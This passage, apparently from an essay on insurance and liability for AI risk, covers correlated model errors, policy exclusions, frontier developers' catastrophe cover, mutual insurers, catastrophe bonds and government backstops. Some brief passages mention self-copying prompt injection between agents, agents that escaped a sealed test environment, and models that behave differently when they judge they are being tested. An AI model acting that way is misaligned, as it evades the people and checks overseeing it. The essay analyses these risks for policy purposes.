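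Trout and colleagues point out that developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, so a hidden weakness has less time to do damage. But an update can also deliver a new fault to every customer on the same day.

Some shared risks come from software between the model and the customer. Researchers found a weakness that could have leaked customer records from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce. Others have shown that a malicious instruction hidden in text can copy itself from one agent to the next, and that some attacks work on many models. Trout and colleagues say that attacks on weaknesses common to all agents have so far been demonstrations, and that security researchers found most of the documented flaws before anyone exploited them widely.

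A new model can also raise everyone's risk without any fault. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April 2026, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. If criminals had such a model, every company with a cyber policy would be easier to attack, including those that use no AI.

Varying the models does not protect insurers from a change in the law. One court ruling that widens liability for AI can make thousands of policies more expensive at once, and Trout and colleagues partly blame unexpected legal changes for the near collapse of American liability insurance in the 1980s. A widely used safety standard might make court rulings more predictable, but if every insured company relied on it and a court found it inadequate, they would all lose their best defence together.

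### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Since 2025, researchers using several methods have consistently found that models share more errors than chance would produce. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed two to seven percentage points more often, depending on the leaderboard. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

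Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of job applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had chosen independently, the share would have been about 0.3 percent. An insurer that covered all 20 employers against discrimination claims might face many claims from the same rejected applicants.

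*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) analyzed the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

The evidence from programming is more encouraging. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which programs written separately often failed on the same inputs. Coding agents wrote 48 versions of the program, using different models and programming languages. In a million tests, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. But voting among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

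Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, that share was below 30 percent.

An insurer could therefore reduce its risk by encouraging customers to use different models, but by much less than the number of models suggests. The number of providers isn't a good guide either. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how similar 38 models were by how much one model's text helped a compression program shorten another's. Even the least similar pairs shared wrong answers more than chance would predict,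 scoring 0.086 on a scale where zero means chance, compared with 0.167 for the most similar pairs.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that any such figure depends on which models and questions researchers choose, and on what they count as independent. Two models may both miss a question because it is hard. The cause matters for explaining the errors, but much less to an insurer, which has to pay every claim whether its customers' agents failed because of similar training or a hard problem.

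A more serious limitation is that a wrong answer on a test is not an insurance claim. If two agents make the same kind of mistake in different months for different clients, the insurer has ordinary losses. Losses accumulate only if many agents face the same difficult question at about the same time. This could plausibly happen with tax advice if a new rule is easy to misread, and accountants using three different models give thousands of clients the same bad advice in one filing season. Underwriters who answered a Lloyd's Market Association survey generally agreed that professional services had considerable potential for AI losses.

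### Better models and the worst year

Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy poses a problem for insurers. Suppose each of the 1,000 customers has a 1 percent chance of an ordinary loss, and there is also a 0.1 percent chance of a fault that hits them all. Now suppose better models cut ordinary losses by four fifths but leave the shared fault as likely as before.

| Chance of an ordinary loss | Expected loss a year | Loss in a 1 in 200 year | Loss if the shared fault happens |
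|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | About $11 million | About $19 million | $1 billion |
| 0.2 percent | About $3 million | About $7 million | $1 billion |

As the insurer's claims record improves, a capital standard based on the 1 in 200 year loss lets it hold less money. The standard doesn't cover the shared fault, because that happens only once in 1,000 years. Meanwhile, the fault's share of the expected loss rises from 9 percent to a third.

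*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in trading decisions. Seven models each responded to 64 market situations. The gap between price and true value explained part of their decisions, and the unexplained part was more alike among more capable models. Sharing a provider made no significant difference to this similarity. Averaging the decisions of any number of such models would remove only about half of the variance.

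They also simulated a stock market. When the AI traders had accurate information, adding more of them brought the price closer to the share's true value. When they all read the same false commentary, which said that the true value was 25 to 30 percent lower than it appeared, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times its baseline once AI did all the trading. This shows that a shared source of information can make models fail together even when the models have not changed. Each simulated market used only one family of models, so the experiment can't show whether a mixture would have done better.

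Real agents may also mislead one another. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which two agents correctly judged a scam to be fake, but then took each other's agreement as confirmation and became overconfident about their system's safety. They expect that at most fifty people in the world study such failures full-time.

### Catastrophe scenarios

Insurers usually prepare for accumulated losses with scenarios that estimate what a particular disaster would cost, as Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have done for cyberattacks. Trout and colleagues want the same for AI, with a defined event and an estimate of the loss expected once in 100 or 250 years.

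*AI Catastrophe Risk*, by the cyber disaster modelling firm CyberCube, describes six families of AI event that together touch nearly every line of property and liability insurance, and it treats AI infrastructure as a possible single point of failure. According to Artemis, CyberCube thinks that if AI becomes core infrastructure, modellers will need to trace how failures at computing, cloud and model providers spread. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports a similar warning from the reinsurance broker. Firms that sell risk models or arrange reinsurance gain business from such warnings.

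Specialists at another reinsurance broker, Guy Carpenter, are less worried. Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* summarises their view that AI alone does not create the single points of failure that usually matter in catastrophe models, though it will probably make cyberattacks more frequent and severe. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Guy Carpenter was discussing cyber events, while a faulty foundation model may do most of its damage through bad advice and wrong decisions, which fall under other policies.

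### How insurers remove the shared fault

The most direct method is to exclude losses caused by a failure of the underlying model, as Trout and colleagues recommend for now. In the opening example, the insurer could then charge about $10,800 for ordinary losses and would not need to hold $1 billion. Trout and colleagues consider accumulation risk low today, or manageable through such exclusions. They call exclusions and low limits blunt but effective, and hope that better modelling will let insurers offer limits in the billions by 2030.

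The exclusion is hard to apply. If an agent gives a client a false answer, the model may have invented it, or the company may have set the agent up badly. Trout and colleagues say that often nobody can tell which without proper logs. American courts generally make the insurer prove that an exclusion applies, so a customer without logs may be in a better position than one whose logs show that the model was at fault. An insurer that relies on this exclusion would need to make logging a condition of cover.

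A *sublimit*, which some insurers already apply to AI losses, caps payouts for one kind of loss below the policy's overall limit. A $100,000 sublimit on each of the 1,000 policies would cut payouts in the worst year from $1 billion to $100 million.

An *aggregation clause* decides whether related losses count as one claim or many. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 million per claim, after a deductible of $10,000, with no yearly maximum. A chatbot gives 200 clients the same wrong advice, and each loses $50,000. The insurer pays $8 million if these are separate claims and $1 million if they are one. But if each client loses only $5,000, the insurer pays nothing for separate claims and $990,000 for a single one. After the attack on the Twin Towers, billions of dollars in insurance payments depended on whether it counted as one event or two.

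Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies state what makes losses related, for example whether similar false answers traced to one bad dataset count as a single loss. Such a clause can limit what one customer collects, but it does not stop 1,000 customers from claiming at once.

Insurers have not settled on these terms. A Verisk executive told Reuters, in a report republished by Carrier Management, that some were discussing exclusions for when one model contributes to losses at many organisations. Xu and colleagues propose treating each kind of loss differently. A clearly logged database change could get ordinary cover, a disputed model answer could get a sublimit and leave part of the loss with the customer, and a faulty model update would need separate arrangements.

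### Who keeps the shared fault

An exclusion leaves the loss with the customer, who can recover little from the model's developer because contracts usually cap the developer's liability at a year's fees. CSIS argues that the loss then moves down to smaller businesses and consumers, who have the least money and bargaining power. Customers also bore most of the cost of the CrowdStrike outage.

The refund company from the earlier example shows why this might not make anyone more careful. It insures ordinary errors and has dropped human review, and its agent handles 100,000 requests a year. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that a bad model update makes the agent get a fifth of requests wrong for one week. That week would produce about 385 errors and $154,000 in claims, which the policy excludes.

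The company's expected cost is only $1,540 a year. Full human review would catch 80 percent of those errors and save about $1,230 a year, so the exclusion gives the company almost no reason to bring the reviewers back. If 1,000 similar companies used the same model, the bad week would produce $154 million in claims. At $1,500 per error, customers would suffer about $577 million of harm.

The company could limit the damage with a much cheaper review of a random 1 percent of requests, costing $2,000 a year. The review would have about a four in five chance of finding an error in the first half of the bad week, but would almost never find one in an ordinary week. Suppose this early warning halved the damage.

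| Who bears the cost of the bad week | What the sample checks save each year | Worth $2,000? |
|---|---|---|
| The company, under an exclusion | $770 | No |
| Everyone harmed | $2,900 | Yes |
| An insurer that covers all 1,000 companies and holds capital for it | $7,700 | Yes |

The last row uses the price from the opening example, where insuring a shared fault costs ten times its expected loss. An insurer that covered the shared fault would have a strong reason to insist on sample checks. Once it excludes the fault, it has little reason to ask for them because little of its money is at stake. The figures are invented, and few companies would willingly pay that much for the extra cover. Still, insuring ordinary errors while excluding shared ones may help autonomy spread and also remove the party with the most to gain from catching a shared fault early.

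This division of losses is not yet common, because most of insurers' exposure to AI agents still comes from policies that don't mention AI. If a widely used model failed badly before those policies were changed, many insurers would have to pay for a shared loss they had not included in their premiums.

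## Frontier AI developers: harms larger than any policy

When insurers exclude the failure of a foundation model, the losses stay with the companies that relied on it. Some of these companies will try to recover their money from the *frontier developer*, the company that trained the model. A developer could also face claims from people who never used its product, for example if its model helped a terrorist make a pathogen. Such harm could cost more than any insurer could pay and more than the developer is worth.

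### What cover developers have

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one source said the true figure was much lower. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle large claims.

Developers also hold ordinary business policies. Trout wrote in 2025 that corporate customers practically insist on general liability and cyber cover, and that brokers expected existing policies to pay for most AI failures seen by then. Those policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for a single error, however many people sue over it. A developer may therefore have reasonable cover for a chatbot's false answer but almost none for a disaster.

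Even a copyright claim can exceed a developer's insurance. Sellers's *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026) reports that insurance did not cover all of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors. The company paid the first $450 million in August 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Music publishers are seeking more than $3 billion in a separate case, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*.

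In October 2026, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The warning appeared in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before they sell shares to the public. Anthropic also said that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company believes the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident.

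Companies list almost every risk they can think of in an S-1, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning about humanity is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a disaster is. The warning about insurance is better evidence, because the company knows what its own policies cover.

Investors bought the shares anyway. In November Anthropic sold them above its expected price range, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion. In the 1950s utilities refused to build reactors until Congress limited their liability. Anthropic's investors asked for no such limit, probably because the business was already growing quickly and shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. Frontier developers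 evidently don't need catastrophe cover to go ahead.

### The most that insurers can pay

Trout and colleagues expect disasters costing in the low tens of billions of dollars to strain private insurers without exhausting them. They call larger losses almost uninsurable. Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, cover a few billion dollars each, and some companies hold several.

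American property and liability insurers have about $1.1 trillion in surplus, the money they hold beyond what they expect to pay. But that surplus has to support promises to policyholders, such as the owners of homes, cars and factories, that Trout roughly estimates at $30 trillion to $45 trillion, so insurers cannot commit much of it to one AI company.

COVID-19 caused direct health losses of more than $10 trillion in the United States alone, according to Trout and colleagues. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic of that size, a $20 billion policy would cover less than 0.2 percent of those US losses.

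The largest developers could pay $20 billion themselves. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before it sold shares, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026). Trout concluded in 2025 that insurance would do little to make the biggest firms less judgment-proof, and their growth since then has strengthened that conclusion. Insurance could help more with smaller developers, which might not survive a $1 billion claim.

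### When a larger disaster costs the company no more

Suppose each disaster in the table has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year, and the developer is liable for all the damage. The developer still cannot lose more than it is worth.

| Cost of the disaster | Expected cost to everyone | Expected loss to a company worth $1.5 trillion | Expected loss to a company worth $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
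| $100 billion | $10 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| $2 trillion | $200 million | $150 million | $1 million |
| $10 trillion | $1 billion | $150 million | $1 million |

A company worth $1.5 trillion has good reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster, but no more financial reason to prevent a $10 trillion disaster than a $2 trillion one, because either would wipe it out. If a safeguard costing $400 million a year would remove the $10 trillion risk, society would gain from it, but the company would save only $150 million a year in expected losses. A company worth $10 billion has the same financial incentive to prevent all three disasters. OpenAI said in March that it was worth $852 billion, according to WNYC's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*, so a smaller disaster would wipe it out than would wipe out Anthropic.

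The table overstates how much liability law can do. Most of a $1.5 trillion valuation is a forecast of future profits, which a disaster would destroy. Victims would have to collect from the company's cash and other assets, alongside other creditors, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. Shareholders might also lose everything well before the damage reached $1.5 trillion. If a $200 billion disaster would ruin the company, shareholders have no financial reason to care whether the damage goes beyond that.

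The people who run a developer also have nonfinancial reasons to avoid a disaster. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects. Its founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters through a special share that pays them nothing. These arrangements could restrain the company more than a lawsuit would.

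However, they have to compete with pressure from rivals. Anthropic told investors that delaying or withholding a model for further testing could hurt its competitive position. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the company will accept outside evaluators but won't slow development unless the rest of the industry does too.

### Caps and immunities

A developer may owe less than accident law suggests, because legislators can limit its penalties or its liability. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The cap does not limit what victims can claim in court, but it keeps the fine for hiding a warning sign very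 small relative to that revenue.

Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected developers from liability for harms such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. A developer would have qualified if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

A developer with that protection would have little liability for catastrophes to insure, so no insurer would be monitoring it. Trout and colleagues object to giving companies blanket immunity in exchange for a certificate. Trout would also limit developers' liability for catastrophes, but would make it strict up to that limit. The cap on nuclear liability came with compulsory insurance, whereas immunity in return for published reports would give developers the benefit of a cap without providing anything for victims.

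### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts cannot make a company pay for a disaster that bankrupts it. Weil therefore wants them to award punitive damages earlier, when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked causing a much larger one.

In the last row of the table, the company ignores $850 million of the expected cost. Suppose the same flaw has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a small accident with $10 million of harm. To make the company account for that $850 million, a court would have to add $85 billion to the compensation for the small accident. The company would still be solvent, so it could probably pay.

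Trout raised several problems with this in 2024. The punitive award in the example is 8,500 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten times or more will satisfy the Constitution. Small accidents that are reliable signs of larger ones may also be hard to find. Courts would have to estimate the connection between the two with little evidence, and developers might decide that good lawyers are a better investment than safety.

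The break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard that estimate would be to make. OpenAI's agents did modest damage, but they had escaped a sealed test environment, a kind of failure people worry about in more capable systems. One expert might put the yearly chance of a related $10 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million. By the method in the example, the second expert's figure would support an award one-hundredth as large.

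If courts made such awards, developers would have a strong reason to hold back a system that kept having small accidents, but also a reason to conceal those accidents. SB 53 caps the fine for concealment at $1 million per violation, while an award could reach billions. Weil's proposal would therefore work much better alongside an incident-reporting law with serious penalties.

### A mutual insurer for catastrophes

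Trout would require the largest developers to insure against catastrophes only, leaving their ordinary claims to the existing market. The proposed law would encourage them to form a mutual insurer, which they would own together. It would bar *pure captives*, insurers owned by the one company they cover, because a developer insured this way only moves its own money around.

The premium would do little to change a developer's behaviour. If the $10 trillion disaster were the only risk, a $20 billion policy would have expected claims of $2 million a year and a premium of perhaps $3 million. A mutual could offer more cover if its members pledged their own money, but six members pledging $50 billion each would cover only 3 percent of the damage.

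Trout's case rests on other reasons firms take too little care, including overconfidence and underfunded safety research. Frontier developers also race for market share, and a disaster at one would damage the reputation of all of them. A mutual insurer could pay for research for all its members and send inspectors whom a single developer would never invite. The model is the nuclear utilities' mutual insurer and inspection institute.

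Trout considers the objections that nobody can price these risks, that insurers would become a powerful lobby, and that the scheme might displace ordinary regulation. Another problem is that a mutual for frontier AI would have only a few members, all competing for the same customers. If the law required cover and the mutual could refuse it, its members could block a competitor's model, and the competitor would call the refusal anticompetitive. If the mutual never refused, a dangerous system would be insured and go ahead.

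The nuclear precedent suggests that companies in the same industry find it hard to stop one another. The nuclear industry's institute pressed the owner of Peach Bottom for years, but the plant shut down only when a regulator ordered it. A mutual insurer would probably improve developers' everyday precautions. It could stop a dangerous system only if a public authority backed its refusals to insure, and the cover would then work much like a government permit.

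### Making rivals pay

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Benjamin Gil Friedman proposes that when liability bankrupts one developer, the rest of the industry should share what that developer cannot pay. Victims could recover more, and developers would have a reason to monitor one another.

Suppose the other developers are together worth $6 trillion. In a $10 trillion disaster, the company responsible would pay up to $1.5 trillion, the others would pay up to $6 trillion, and the remaining $2.5 trillion of losses would go uncompensated. The company responsible still faces an expected loss of $150 million a year, while its rivals' combined expected loss rises from nothing to $600 million a year. The scheme can therefore improve safety only if the rivals can influence the company.

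Some AI developers could impose safety conditions on a rival. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic but also sells it computing power, and could write such conditions into the contract. Other developers would know little about what a competitor was training, and would have to share secrets to find out.

Much of the money might also disappear when victims needed it. Trout and colleagues report that the leading AI companies account for roughly three quarters of the American stock market's returns since ChatGPT appeared, and they worry that a catastrophic failure could trigger a sell-off. A disaster that bankrupted one developer could easily halve the value of the others, which would shrink the pool in the example to $3 trillion. Reactor owners have a similar problem, but most also sell electricity from other sources.

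Shared liability could slow a dangerous system if suppliers and rivals used their leverage. But careful companies would pay for others' recklessness whatever they did, which could leave them with less to gain from being careful and more reason to lobby against new competitors.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already sell some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put, say, $1 billion into a trust and receive a high rate of interest. If a disaster specified in the bond happens, the insurer takes the money to pay claims. Otherwise the investors get it back at the end of the term.

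Some writers hope that such bonds would also reveal how dangerous investors think frontier AI is. Investors who accepted 3 percentage points a year above the safe rate of interest would presumably put the yearly chance of losing their money at less than 3 percent. A rise in that extra interest after a developer announced a new model would be a public warning.

Trout and colleagues doubt that the warning would be reliable, because developers know far more about their systems than investors do. Someone would also have to carry out an expensive assessment before the bond could be sold. This kind of cover is costly because investors must put up the full amount in advance, and it makes up only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover. Hurricane bonds appeal to investors largely because a hurricane rarely hurts their other investments. An AI disaster could crash the stock market, so investors would want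 much more interest to take on that risk.

Bondholders do not inspect anyone or refuse permission for anything, so the bonds alone would do more to let a system go ahead with some cover than to slow it. Regulators could still use the bonds' price as one sign of danger.

### A government backstop with fees

Trout and colleagues argue that the government already insures AI disasters without charging for it. No government could credibly promise to abandon the victims of a catastrophe or let a critical industry collapse, so developers and their investors can count on some help.

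They also fear what insurers would do afterwards. The attacks of September 11, 2001 destroyed lives and property worth about $56 billion in today's money, but the total economic cost was closer to $150 billion. Insurers quickly excluded terrorism from their coverage. Airlines and builders could not meet the insurance conditions in their loans, so flights and large construction projects stopped until the government stepped in. The federal backstop that followed brought insurers back, but it was a subsidy, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that it made companies less careful.

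If the government agreed to a backstop in advance, it could ask for something in return, such as stronger security or the right to inspect. Trout's 2024 proposal would require any developer training a model above a certain size to join a federal programme and pay a fee for each training run, based on the risk of a disaster. At a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, the fee would be about $1 billion.

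Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate that chance, so the government would survey experts, including the developers' own. Trout would reward them using a method called the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, invented by the psychologist Drazen Prelec. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. The reward for an answer depends on

log(share who gave the answer / share whom respondents predicted would give it)

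If 30 percent of experts say that the risk exceeds 1 in 1,000, but respondents predicted that only 15 percent would, everyone who gave that answer earns a positive score. The method works because people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people think it is. An honest answer therefore has the best chance of being more common than predicted, provided that most other people are honest too.

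Developers would still gain by understating the danger. If a developer's answers halved a $1 billion fee, the developer would save $500 million, far more than any likely reward. Trout suggests leaving a developer's answers out of the calculation of its own fee. Each developer would then have a reason to give honest, or even pessimistic, answers about its rivals, but the government would have to stop developers from colluding.

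The fees would help to pay for safety research. Developers would contribute to the projects they valued, and the government would raise each project's total to

(√a + √b + √c + …)²

where a, b and c are the separate contributions. Four developers giving $1 million each would bring a project $16 million. One developer giving $4 million would bring it only $4 million. The formula therefore favours research that helps the whole industry, which is the kind that a single company has least reason to fund.

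Of all these remedies, only the fee would charge a developer the full expected cost before it built the system. But a developer that expected to earn more than $1 billion from the model would still pay and carry on. The experts surveyed may also be wrong in the same direction. Trout acknowledges that both mechanisms need more testing. A backstop with a low or uniform fee, like the one the first nuclear plants paid, would mostly help dangerous systems go ahead.

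### Harm that no payment can reach

Human extinction would leave no victims to compensate and no court to order payment. Trout points out that governments, like companies, could not pay damages for such a loss. Liability adds nothing to the reasons people already have to avoid their own deaths. A fee paid beforehand could still deter a developer, but someone would have to set the amount.

Suppose the government valued each of eight billion lives at only $1 million and gave no weight to people not yet born. The expected loss from one training run would then depend on the chance that it led to human extinction.

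| Chance of extinction from one training run | Fee equal to the expected loss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $800 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $8 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | $80 million |

The first fee is more than half of Anthropic's value, so it would amount to a ban, while the last fee would hardly matter to a large developer. Experts disagree widely about the danger, and no test or claims record can distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100 million. Whether the fee prevented the training would therefore depend on a risk estimate that nobody could check.

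The fee would also leave a moral problem, because everyone on Earth would bear the risk, most of them without having agreed to it, and the money would go to one government. This is the clearest example of Cooter's worry that some things should not be for sale.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Shavell argued that regulation has the advantage over liability when the people causing harm could not pay for it or would probably escape a lawsuit. Both conditions would hold if AI caused human extinction. Some people therefore want the government to require safety checks before a developer trains or releases its most powerful models, and to be able to block the training or release.

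Permits need judgement too. A regulator may know less than the developer, and Trout and colleagues argue that rules for new technology tend to arrive too early or too late. But a regulator that cannot tell whether a system is safe can refuse a permit until the developer provides better evidence, whereas under a fee the developer may go ahead once it has paid, even if the fee was based on a guess. Refusing a safe system might prevent a great deal of good. Unlike extinction, that loss is recoverable, as long as the delay does not let a less careful developer take the lead. Trout does not offer the fee as a full substitute for regulation, and hopes that better estimates of risk would make good rules easier to write.

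Trout replies in both papers on insurance that insurers may reduce the largest risks without covering them, as long as smaller disasters have the same causes. An insurer that pays when an agent breaks into a customer's systems has reason to demand secure test environments, tight permissions and monitoring. Those safeguards would also make it harder for a more capable system to escape its developer's control.

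The reply is reasonable for failures that show themselves early, but much weaker for a system that doesn't misbehave until it is powerful enough to succeed, because its insurer would see years of good results. Some models already behave differently when they classify a situation as a test. Safeguards against small failures would help only if they also worked on a system trying to get around them.

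Insurance could also raise the total risk by leading developers to build more systems. That seems unlikely now, since they are building as fast as they can without catastrophe cover. Requiring them to buy it would subject them to an insurer's inspections and probably wouldn't lead them to build much more. A cheap government backstop could do more harm, because it would reassure the lenders and investors who pay for the computing.
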